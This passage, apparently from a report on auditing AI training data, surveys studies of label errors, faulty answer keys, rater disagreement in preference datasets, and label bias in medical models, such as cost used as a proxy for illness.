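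Across all ten datasets, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags on average, and the average error rate was at least 3.3%. The true rate could be higher because nobody checked the items the method had not flagged. Many of the false alarms were odd but correctly labelled pictures, such as a close-up of part of an old sewing machine.

Some of the "errors" in this count have no obvious remedy. The workers agreed on the suggested replacement for 1,428 of the 2,916 ImageNet errors. They saw both objects in 597 pictures, which need a form that accepts two labels. They saw neither object in 293 and reached no majority on 598. Among the film reviews, 552 of the 725 errors had no majority, which may have more to do with the reviews than with the original raters.

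Correcting the labels did not change how the models ranked overall. On the mislabelled pictures, however, larger models matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and matched the corrected labels less often. Random mistakes would be unpredictable, so the larger models must have learned a pattern in the mistakes, presumably because the same labelling process had introduced it into the training set. If mislabelled pictures had been 6% more common in ImageNet's test set, the small model ResNet-18 would have beaten the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels, but a comparison on the original labels would not have shown this.

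### When the model is right and the answer key is wrong

Recent audits of harder tests have found far higher rates of error. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had faculty members and graduate researchers, most of them at Yale, review six physics benchmarks. For four of these, the reviewers examined the 250 questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. In 143 cases, the question or its reference answer was defective. In another 95, the automatic grader had rejected a correct answer. One grader, for example, gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18. The model was wrong on the remaining 12.

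These figures don't give the error rate of the benchmarks as a whole, since the reviewers looked only at questions the model had failed and so missed any mistakes it shared with the answer key. Dropping defective questions from among the failures also raises the score almost automatically. The fairest comparison comes from a fifth benchmark, on condensed matter theory, where experts reviewed every question. They repaired 29 of the 50 questions, dropped one and kept the same grader. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

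Solutions written by experts can also contain such errors. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The team initially marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong, but after checking with the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. In every such case, the corrected solution matched the model's answer. These matches are unlikely to be due to chance, because the team had designed the answers to be hard to guess. The model's final score was 49 out of 50.

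A wrong answer key does more damage in training than in a test. In reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions, the key provides the training signal, so the model loses reward when it gives a correct answer that contradicts the key. Ansari and colleagues warn that training on flawed benchmarks may reinforce wrong behaviour and penalise correct reasoning. They advise developers to expect some errors in any feedback and to choose training methods that tolerate them.

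OpenAI had already used models to look for mistakes in its own training data. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a language model, CriticGPT, to write critiques of code. When the code contained naturally occurring model mistakes, evaluators preferred the critic's comments to a human's in 63% of cases. The team also applied critics to ChatGPT training data rated "flawless" and found hundreds of errors, even though most of these tasks did not involve code.

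The critic models also reported bugs that did not exist, which can lead a reviewer to change something that was correct. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. This supports rechecking work when a model objects to it, rather than assuming the model is right.

### Checking preferences against other reward models

Preference data has no answer key, so an auditor needs another standard. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) used eight reward models that had done well on a public leaderboard. For each pair in HH-RLHF, they counted how many models gave the crowdworker's chosen response the higher score. All eight agreed with the crowdworker on 37% of pairs, four to seven on another 37%, one to three on 19%, and none on 7%.

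Some of the 7% are plain mistakes. In one, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The crowdworker rejected a response that suggested a dog bed and toys, and chose one that advised the user to ask the dog.

To find out why the labels and the reward models diverged, the team drew 160 pairs, 40 from each level of agreement. Three people judged every pair and explained their choices, with "both are good" and "both are bad" among the options. Yeh and colleagues identified six reasons for unreliable choices:

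- a plain mistake by the original rater;
- a question of taste, such as where to go on holiday;
- different criteria, for instance whether to value a direct answer or a follow-up question;
- different thresholds for how bad a shared flaw has to be;
- harmful advice in both responses;
- false or irrelevant content in both responses.

When no reward model agreed with the original label and the new judges also opposed it, 64% of cases were plain mistakes. When the new judges disagreed among themselves, only 2% were mistakes, and nearly all the rest were due to differences in taste, criteria or thresholds.

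Their remedy, *source-aware cleaning*, applies a different rule to each group. It reverses the label if all eight reward models oppose it. In the harmlessness data, it removes pairs where only one to three models agree with the label, because both responses in those pairs are often bad. It keeps everything else, including the disputes over taste. The team trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the cleaned data and another on the original data. GPT-4o compared the two copies' answers to 100 prompts and judged the answer from the copy trained on cleaned data at least as good in 77% of cases.

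That result is encouraging but modest, since ties count towards the 77% and the judge was a model. The paper also reports that accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but each model was tested on a different test set, and the second set had been cleaned in the same way. Removing hard pairs from a test makes it easier whether or not the labels improve. The reversal rule is also crude, because about a third of the disputed labels that the team examined in the group where it applies were not plain mistakes. For some of those, neither response deserved to win. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), which compares 13 ways of cleaning preference data, notes that such methods had not been systematically tested across datasets.

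### Describing what raters reward

Checking pairs one at a time can miss a preference that runs through thousands of them. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use a three-step method to look for such patterns without deciding in advance what they might be.

First, software converts each response in a pair into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four for any one pair. Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a description of the feature. The team keeps the description only if a second language model can tell, from that description alone, which response in other pairs has more of the feature. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how much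 each feature changes a response's chance of being chosen, controlling for the response's length.

A full reward model predicts choices better than chance, and the features recover about two-thirds of that advantage. In a set of pairs with written explanations from raters, 60% of the explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

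| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives advice without asking clarifying questions | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
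| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

The first row shows the pharmacy's problem in real data, where crowdworkers rewarded responses that gave advice without asking questions. The datasets also conflict. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers preferred responses that refused to help with something violent or illegal, while Chatbot Arena's visitors voted against refusals more strongly than against anything else. Many developers mix the two datasets and so train on contradictory signals.

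When Movva and colleagues read the pairs behind the figure for sustainability, they found that Community Alignment's raters had mostly rejected remarks about sustainability that had nothing to do with the question. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Each choice may have been sensible, but a reward model could still learn to mark down the subject where it matters. The dataset needs more questions to which sustainability is relevant, rather than new labels.

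Chatbot Arena's votes against refusals were better suited to relabelling. In the pairs where the feature was strongest, one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other often supplied unsafe content. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of up to 1,000 such pairs and trained a reward model on the relabelled data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of a standard test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%). Its accuracy on other subjects, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not change detectably.

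The voters preferred the response that gave them what they had asked for, and they had not misread anything. The audit found this preference and measured its strength, but the researchers decided that a model should not learn it.

### Audits inside two development projects

Developers now build such checks into how they produce models. *WeVisOne-VL* (Liang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Tencent trained a model to find and outline objects in pictures. The team's collection has over 100 million images and about 3.6 billion boxes marking objects. Other models draw and check most of the boxes, and people check a sample of the results.

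After each round of training, the team groups the new model's errors by type and selects typical cases for review. If the review finds the label was right, the label stays, and the example may appear more often in the next round. If the label was wrong, the team corrects or regenerates it. Cases that the review cannot settle stay out of training. The team therefore treats the model's disagreement with a label only as a reason to investigate. It also records which model version exposed each error and keeps a fixed set of examples out of training to monitor later versions.

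To teach the model when to answer that an object is absent, the team pairs a picture of a red car with a request for a blue one. A detector that finds no blue car may have missed one, so a person or another system has to check the whole picture before labeling the object "absent".

*No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI on training a language model from scratch, describes an audit that began with strange outputs instead of suspicious labels. The model had learned what to produce from text rather than ratings. During two trial runs, AI agents noticed three odd patterns in the model's responses, wrote detectors for them and searched all 1,053 subsets of the training data. People decided which leads to follow first, and the agents then traced each pattern back through the processing stages to its source.

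- Given only the word "deepseek", the model produced what looked like a secret access key, followed by endless copies of one block of settings. The cause was a set of poorly cleaned configuration files in the collection of code.
- Asked to recommend a dinner, the model posed itself a multiple-choice question about whether a sentence made sense. A public set of questions and answers contained a large number of these, generated by machine, and the filter had let them through.
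- Given a marker announcing a new example, the model wrote one division problem after another, all nearly identical. The project had used a language model to generate exercises, and the prompt for it allowed too little variety.

The agents proposed repairs, and people approved or rejected them. The first two repairs corrected the data by removing more of what the team had collected, and the third corrected the process by changing the prompt that generated the exercises. The model's overall scores improved after the repairs, but the team also changed other data and settings between runs, so the improvement can't show how much these three repairs contributed.

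All three faults were unusually easy to trace because the model reproduced recognisable text. A habit such as sycophancy is harder to trace because there is no particular phrase to search for.

### What audits miss

Confident learning depends on mistakes being uncommon. Suppose raters label 90% of leopards photographed at night as jaguars because the spots are hard to see. A well-trained model will then give these pictures about a 0.9 probability of being jaguars, so the audit will miss the wrong labels and flag the few correct ones. The method assumes that every leopard is equally likely to be mislabeled, which is not true here. Reviewers who know leopards well might catch the problem, but reviewers who struggle with the same dark pictures would replace the remaining correct labels with wrong ones.

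The flags from confident learning are an imperfect guide even to ordinary mistakes. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared them with human judgments of the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and found that the flagged errors did not match the ones people recognised.

Using an outside model helps only if it has not learned the same fault. Yeh and colleagues used eight reward models trained on other preference data, which makes them better suited to checking HH-RLHF than models trained on HH-RLHF itself. But the raters who produced that other data may share the HH-RLHF crowdworkers' biases. Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models favour agreement on some kinds of prompt. On those prompts, if a rater had rewarded flattery, a panel of similar models would tend to give the flattering response the higher score too, and the pair would pass as reliable.

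Movva and colleagues' method can reveal a leaning that every rater shares, because it describes the raters' choices without comparing them to another judge's. It can't reveal a preference that raters had no chance to express in the pairs they saw. In PRISM, the responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, a single model was instructed to reflect diverse values in the four responses it wrote to each prompt, and these differed much more in content. If none of the drafts a pharmacy shows its raters mentions kidneys, no audit of the ratings can show whether raters would have valued a question about them.

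## When raters disagree, is something wrong with the rating?

Raters can disagree even when they all follow the instructions, so a split is not necessarily a fault in the data. Yeh and colleagues, in their audit of HH-RLHF, traced very few splits to plain mistakes. Developers often settle a split by keeping the majority's choice, but whether it needs a correction, and where, depends on its cause.

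### Five sources of disagreement

Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on labelling and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They distinguish five sources of faulty or conflicting labels, each with its own remedy.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The rater does not follow the instructions | A tired rater marks a sarcastic review as positive because it contains the word "great" | Retrain the rater, give feedback or drop the rater's labels |
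| Ambiguity | The instructions do not settle the case | Raters draw a box around every person in a street photograph, and nobody has told them whether a face on a billboard counts | Rewrite the instructions or the categories |
| Impossibility | The item lacks the necessary information | Raters judge how clear a website's terms of service are, but see only plain text without the bold type and font sizes | Prepare the data differently or remove the item |
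| Subjectivity | The answer depends on the rater's values, beliefs or assumptions | Raters judge the skin tone of a person in a photograph | Make the instructions or the categories more precise |
| Identity | The label comes from the wrong kind of rater | A worker hired to give a human opinion pastes the question into a chatbot | Remove labels from outside the intended group |

An agreement score does not show why raters disagree, so a team needs other evidence. Showing raters some items twice helps separate slips from opinions, because a rater who slipped will often change their answer, while one with a firm opinion will usually repeat it. A "cannot tell" button helps distinguish items with too little information from gaps in the instructions.

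Raising agreement can also make the labels worse. One of the interviewed researchers studied gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, where speakers constantly interrupt each other. When interruptions broke up a remark about a woman's sexual behaviour, raters could not tell whether to count it once or three times. The team raised agreement by having raters label longer passages, each counted once. But the new labels no longer recorded repetition, and a jury may give more weight to a claim it hears five times.

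*The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training* (B. Z. Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Harvey and colleagues cite, found that managers often treat all labels with low agreement as rater error, reject the work and refuse to pay for it. But if the instructions never mentioned billboards, new raters will split in the same way. The threat of losing pay also gives raters a reason to guess what the majority will answer, which would raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) describes platforms that give workers no way to send feedback, so a rater who notices the gap in the instructions may be unable to report it.

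### What people disagree about when they compare chatbot answers

For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual judgments behind two preference datasets whose publishers had released only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The team counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different responses and at least one of them felt strongly. Raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

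The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded why the raters might have disagreed. Seven of their ten causes appear below. The percentages overlap because a disagreement could have several causes.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Advice on a gold or silver necklace in 356 words or in 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | A comparison of two styles of hot pot as a list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
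| Taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, one assuming more physics | 10% | 10% |
| Unclear request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one model describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Manner of refusing | Two ways of rejecting a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
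| Faults in a response | A false statement that some raters miss or excuse | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues estimate that factors such as style or an unclear request influence more than 75% of the disagreements. If so, hiring more careful raters would not resolve most of them. However, the researchers inferred the causes by reading the pairs, and they agreed only moderately with one another on what the causes were.

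Standard reward models handle such splits badly. Developers usually train them on the majority's choice, so a vote of three to two counts the same as a unanimous one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an even split should produce equal scores, so training on every rater's choice ought to make a model less confident about divisive pairs. When Zhang and colleagues tried this on MultiPref, the model's average confidence in the response it scored higher fell from 79% to 67% even on pairs where raters agreed. Its scores still failed to distinguish a divisive pair from one on which raters agreed, identifying the divisive one only 44% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

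A single score cannot show whether raters are divided. Two responses may get equal scores because everybody finds them equally good, or because half the raters love one and half love the other. The team therefore trained a model that predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each response's reward. It treats a rater's verdict as the difference between two random draws, one from each response's distribution. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction is a tie, and a difference of 1.5 or more is a strong preference.

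Suppose two responses have the same mean and the draws are independent. If each has a spread of 0.2, the difference has a spread of √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28, and 92% of raters call a tie. If each has a spread of 1.5, only 19% call a tie and 48% strongly prefer one response or the other.

On MultiPref, this model predicted raters' choices as accurately as the standard one. It also identified the divisive pair 61.5% of the time, which is a modest success.

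Language models used as judges also pick winners where people are divided. On MultiPref, one such judge declared a winner in 73.8% of diverging pairs and 73.1% of pairs on which raters agreed. The researchers also inspected the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a public test that uses a model as judge. For six of those prompts, a chatbot had asked the user to clarify an unclear request, and its response lost in five of the six cases. A pharmacy that replaced its raters with such a judge might again end up with an assistant that doesn't ask about kidneys.

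### Do raters hold the preferences they report?

A rater who picks the shorter answer may have no settled preference for short answers. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on a long tradition in survey research, including a 1964 study in which Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question months apart. They sort raters' responses into four types:

- A *non-attitude* comes from someone who has no opinion and answers because the form requires it. It says nothing about the person's values, and developers should leave it out or give it little weight.
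- A *constructed preference* is one that the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out. It carries some information but may change with the wording, so developers should improve how they ask.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from a bad form or a misread task. Developers should fix the form or screen the raters.
- A *genuine preference* stays much the same over time and across wordings. Models can learn from it, and where raters' genuine preferences differ, developers should represent the difference.

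The team looked for these types in PRISM, where people score chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which the same rater scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, which a reader could find balanced or evasive.

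These counts cannot show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM, because the team classified only inconsistent ratings. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment of the content. They counted the greeting as a non-attitude because they could think of no plausible reason to have a preference about it.

A second test used *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which raters in the United States scored prompts for harm from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues chose three pairs of prompts that they judged to make the same request in different words. A rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one rater scored 100 and 0. But the reactor requests averaged 80 and 65 across raters, so they may not be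 as equivalent as the researchers assumed.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined whether inconsistent raters change the majority's verdict on harm. They calculated an inconsistency score for each rater in *PluriHarms* by dividing the variance of the rater's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variance expected among the same number of that rater's ratings picked at random. They then split the raters at the median inconsistency score.

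For each prompt, researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict, with 50 out of 100 as the threshold for harm. Removing the more inconsistent raters reversed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also gave scores about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency was not random noise around a shared opinion.

The 18.6% figure warrants caution. The paper's appendix reports 17 reversed prompts when only the more consistent half of the raters votes and 11 when only the less consistent half does, but it doesn't explain how these counts relate to the percentage. With only five voters, some borderline prompts would change sides no matter which raters the team removed.

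A careful rater can also look inconsistent on this measure. In one prompt about self-injury, the user asks which household items are dangerous in order to avoid them. In another, the user asks much the same thing without giving a reason. Ghafouri and colleagues say the second deserves a higher harm score. A rater who follows their reasoning will show more variance within the theme than one who gives every prompt about self-injury a 95. This may explain part of the link between consistency and severity. The team leaves open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

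### Can raters explain their choices?

People can give reasons for choices they never made, which psychologists call *choice blindness*, so asking raters for their reasons may not reveal why they disagree. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this on 50 people recruited online, each of whom compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. In four of the trials, Wu showed them the response they had rejected on the next page, said it was the one they had selected, and asked them to justify the choice.

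Participants noticed the swap in 9% of the 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps. One participant had chosen a response linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which says that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

This doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the swap came after the choice, which a real platform would have recorded correctly. The page also showed only one response, so some participants may have forgotten the wording or felt reluctant to object. But the experiment does weaken written explanations as evidence, because an explanation can be fluent and sincere without giving the real reason for the choice. Yeh and colleagues relied on such explanations to classify disputes, and Movva and colleagues used them to check their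 features.

Wu also found that participants agreed with the original HH-RLHF label only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Wu also deliberately reversed some of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the result. Reversing a random 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer would probably overlook. The choice of pairs mattered much more. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the largest differences in score changed the smaller model's choice on 23% of test pairs, while reversing the 30% with the smallest differences changed it on 40%. Raters are most likely to waver on these close pairs, so tests with random errors may underestimate the harm from unstable judgments.

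### The proposed audit of raters' states

A rater's judgment may also shift during the work, for example after hours of distressing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate the possible effect with invented numbers, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose raters make 20% of their judgments under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a comforting response. An even split then becomes 53 to 47, and the comforting response gains about 0.12 in reward.

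Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for traces of the shift in models' writing. They expect affected models to respond to people in distress by validating their feelings at once and delaying practical help. Their planned pilot would give 200 prompts to three successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open language model. It would test whether software can measure these features reliably, whether they occur together, and whether they are stronger in responses to distress than to neutral questions.

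Even a clear positive result would not show that strained raters caused the pattern. GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the new comparisons used to train Tulu, so no human rater's state could have directly affected those ratings. A causal test would need records of raters' work over time, or an experiment comparing their choices under neutral and stressful conditions.

### Physicians disagree too

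Experts disagree too. In HealthBench, an OpenAI test of how well chatbots answer health questions, physicians judge whether a response meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 such judgments by 186 physicians. Two physicians judged nearly every pairing of response and criterion, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all pairings.

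Physicians found the criterion met 77% of the time. Two physicians who each said yes at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The actual disagreement rate is only about a third lower. When two physicians disagree, there is no majority, so any single label is arbitrary.

A few unusually strict or lenient physicians do not account for the disagreement. Differences between individual physicians explain 2.4% of the variance in the verdicts, and differences between criteria explain 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% comes from the particular case, how a particular physician reacts to it, and chance. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by just 0.06 percentage points, so filtering out raters, a standard remedy for error, would barely reduce disagreement here.

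Missing information matters more. In a separate process, physicians had classified many of the users' messages by the kind of uncertainty they involved.

| Uncertainty in the user's message | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Medicine itself has no clear answer | 13.4% |
| Missing facts or unclear wording | 28.0% |

Although physicians can presumably agree that a response should admit what medicine doesn't know, they disagreed most on criteria about seeking missing context, such as a patient's kidney function, splitting in 30% of cases. In Harvey and colleagues' terms, much of this disagreement is impossibility, and adding the missing facts to the test cases should help.

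It would help only a little, because the kind of uncertainty explains about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician judged the same case twice, so the study cannot separate firm differences of opinion from chance. Chance may be important. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study by Jackson and colleagues in which pathologists re-examining breast biopsies with atypical cells repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

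### Should developers keep the disagreement?

Researchers who favour *pluralistic alignment* want models to reflect the range of people's views and regard disagreement as information that a majority vote destroys. The majority of a rater pool may also be a poor guide to the wider public. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite Santy and colleagues, who found that datasets and models align disproportionately with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. They also cite Davani and colleagues, who found that models that preserve individual raters' views can outperform models trained on majority votes on subjective tasks. In *PluriHarms*, personalised models predicted harm ratings more accurately than consensus-based models, though all the prompts were in English.

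Ghafouri and colleagues reply that developers should first check whether a rater has a stable view to represent. If someone scores the same greeting 10 one day and 100 another, a personalised model can only learn noise. They would keep disagreement that reflects genuine preferences and treat the rest as a measurement problem.

The success of personalised models partly rebuts this reply, since nobody can predict pure noise. But predictable differences aren't always differences in values. A personalised model would also reproduce the habits of someone who scores everything 20 points higher than other people, or who takes "harmful" to mean "offensive".

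Keeping only stable views also has a drawback. Someone who wavers over a hard moral question may be weighing real considerations on both sides, and removing such people leaves a panel that looks more certain than the public is. In *PluriHarms*, it would also leave a stricter one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who prefers one response in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning, provided the variation comes from legitimate considerations and not from accidents of wording or order.

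A chatbot can easily accommodate some stable disagreements, for example by giving short answers to one user and long ones to another. Others require a single policy. MultiPref's raters, for instance, split on whether a model should explain how to discipline a pet physically. One possible rule, which Zhang and colleagues mention, is to refuse whenever anyone thinks the model should. A developer who adopts this rule can no longer judge the model by the majority's preferences, because the model will lose votes whenever it follows the rule by refusing a request that most raters wanted it to answer.

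## What have models trained on hospital data revealed about medical practice?

Hospitals produce training signals without hiring raters. Developers train models on records of how urgent nurses judged each case to be, which tests doctors ordered, how radiologists graded X-rays and what insurers were billed. Hospital records also include laboratory results and deaths, which rating forms lack, so researchers can sometimes check a decision against the patient's later health. Several teams have used such checks to trace a model's fault to the medical practice behind its data.

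### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many US health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used products.

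The product gives each patient a risk score. At the hospital the team studied, patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and the software prompted primary care doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. The team had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all insured.

If the score measured need, Black and White patients with the same score would be about equally ill. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function and anaemia at the same score. To estimate how many places this affected, the team ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black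 share of the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year, and it did this about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, those costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A developer who checked the model only against its training target would have found little wrong.

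The fault lay in using cost to measure illness. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific conditions. They had less inpatient surgery and specialist care, but more emergency care and dialysis. Suppose two patients have the same four illnesses. One sees a specialist every few months and costs $9,000 a year, while the other can't get time off work and costs $7,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the first patient as needier, so predicting cost more accurately would not fix the problem.

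Earlier research suggests several causes of the difference in spending, though Obermeyer and colleagues did not measure them. Travel, work and childcare can keep even insured patients away from a clinic. Many Black patients distrust the health system, and doctors may perceive Black patients' pain differently. In one experiment, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. A patient's bill therefore reflects access to care and relations with doctors as well as illness.

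Even so, cost was a reasonable choice of label. The programmes exist partly to save money, insurers have precise figures for cost, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading products by how well they predicted it.

### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own on the same patients, changing only the target. The first predicted total cost. The second predicted avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

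| Trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label changed the group's racial make-up far more than it changed the usual performance measures, so a developer comparing the three models on those measures could have justified choosing any of them.

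The team took its findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed them by repeating the analysis on its own national data for 3.7 million patients. In that dataset, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, without changing the sample, inputs or training method. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

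Choosing another target changed what the signal records, but this corrected only the developer's part of the process. It did not remove the obstacles that had kept Black patients' spending down or provide any specialist appointments. A fairer score can bring more Black patients into the programme, where they may get better care, but care outside the programme remains unequal.

The new label may also reflect some of that inequality, because a hospital can count a chronic condition only after someone has diagnosed it. Cross, Choma and Onofrey (2024), in *Bias in medical AI*, note that poorer patients receive fewer diagnostic tests for some diseases and are more likely to visit several institutions with separate record systems. A count of diagnoses at one hospital can therefore make them look healthier than they are.

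Doctors decided whether to enrol patients who did not qualify for the programme automatically, and Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much this human check reduced the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled the same share of patients at each score but picked them at random, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score. Doctors had the patients' records but undid only a small part of the bias, partly because enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as which practice a patient attended.

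### A grading scale that misses part of the disease

Clinicians' records can mislead a model even when the clinicians follow their professional rules exactly. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays on the 0-to-4 Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in White British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage inside it that the scale does not measure. A model trained only to reproduce radiologists' grades could not help decide between these explanations, because it would have the same omissions as the scale.

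Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, discuss a study in which Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network on X-rays, using patients' own reports of pain as the main training target. Patients had answered questions about pain during everyday movements, such as straightening the knee, and their answers gave a score from 0 to 100, which the network learned to predict. The team trained it on about 25,000 images from 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 others.

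Black patients in the test group reported pain that averaged 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Among patients with the same grade from a radiologist, the difference was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9% of it. Among patients with the same score from the network, the difference was 6.1 points, so the score accounted for 43%. The network's score also accounted for more of the extra pain among patients with lower incomes (32%, compared with 16% for the grade) and among those without a college degree (30%, compared with 8%).

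The X-rays therefore contained signs of pain that the standard grading misses. How well the network found them depended on which patients were in the training data. When the team removed all Black patients from the training set, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the racial difference as the radiologists' grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets explained, on average, 4.9 times as much as the grade.

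Grote and Keeling object that the researchers assume the causes lie inside the knee but give no causal explanation. The objection has some force, since a feature of an X-ray can predict pain without causing it. A job with a lot of kneeling, for instance, might leave visible wear and also hurt the knee in ways that no X-ray shows. The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations. The network predicted pain within racial groups as well as between them, so it was not merely detecting race, and they found no sign that it was merely detecting body weight. But they could not tell which features it used, and it explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. The study is good evidence that the scale is incomplete, but it does not identify what the scale should include.

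The omission could affect treatment, because patients with higher grades are more likely to get a knee replacement. The researchers simulated replacing the grade with the network's score while classing the same number of knees as severe. This doubled the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for surgery, from 11% to 22%. They call this part of their analysis speculative, since they could not observe how surgeons decide or whether the additional patients would benefit.

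Such a network might be more accurate for Black patients than for White ones. Grote and Keeling argue that hospitals may still use it, as long as clinicians make fair final decisions with its help. This puts a heavy burden on the clinicians. In the care programme, doctors' final decisions stayed close to those the software's scores alone would have produced.

### Testing for heart attack

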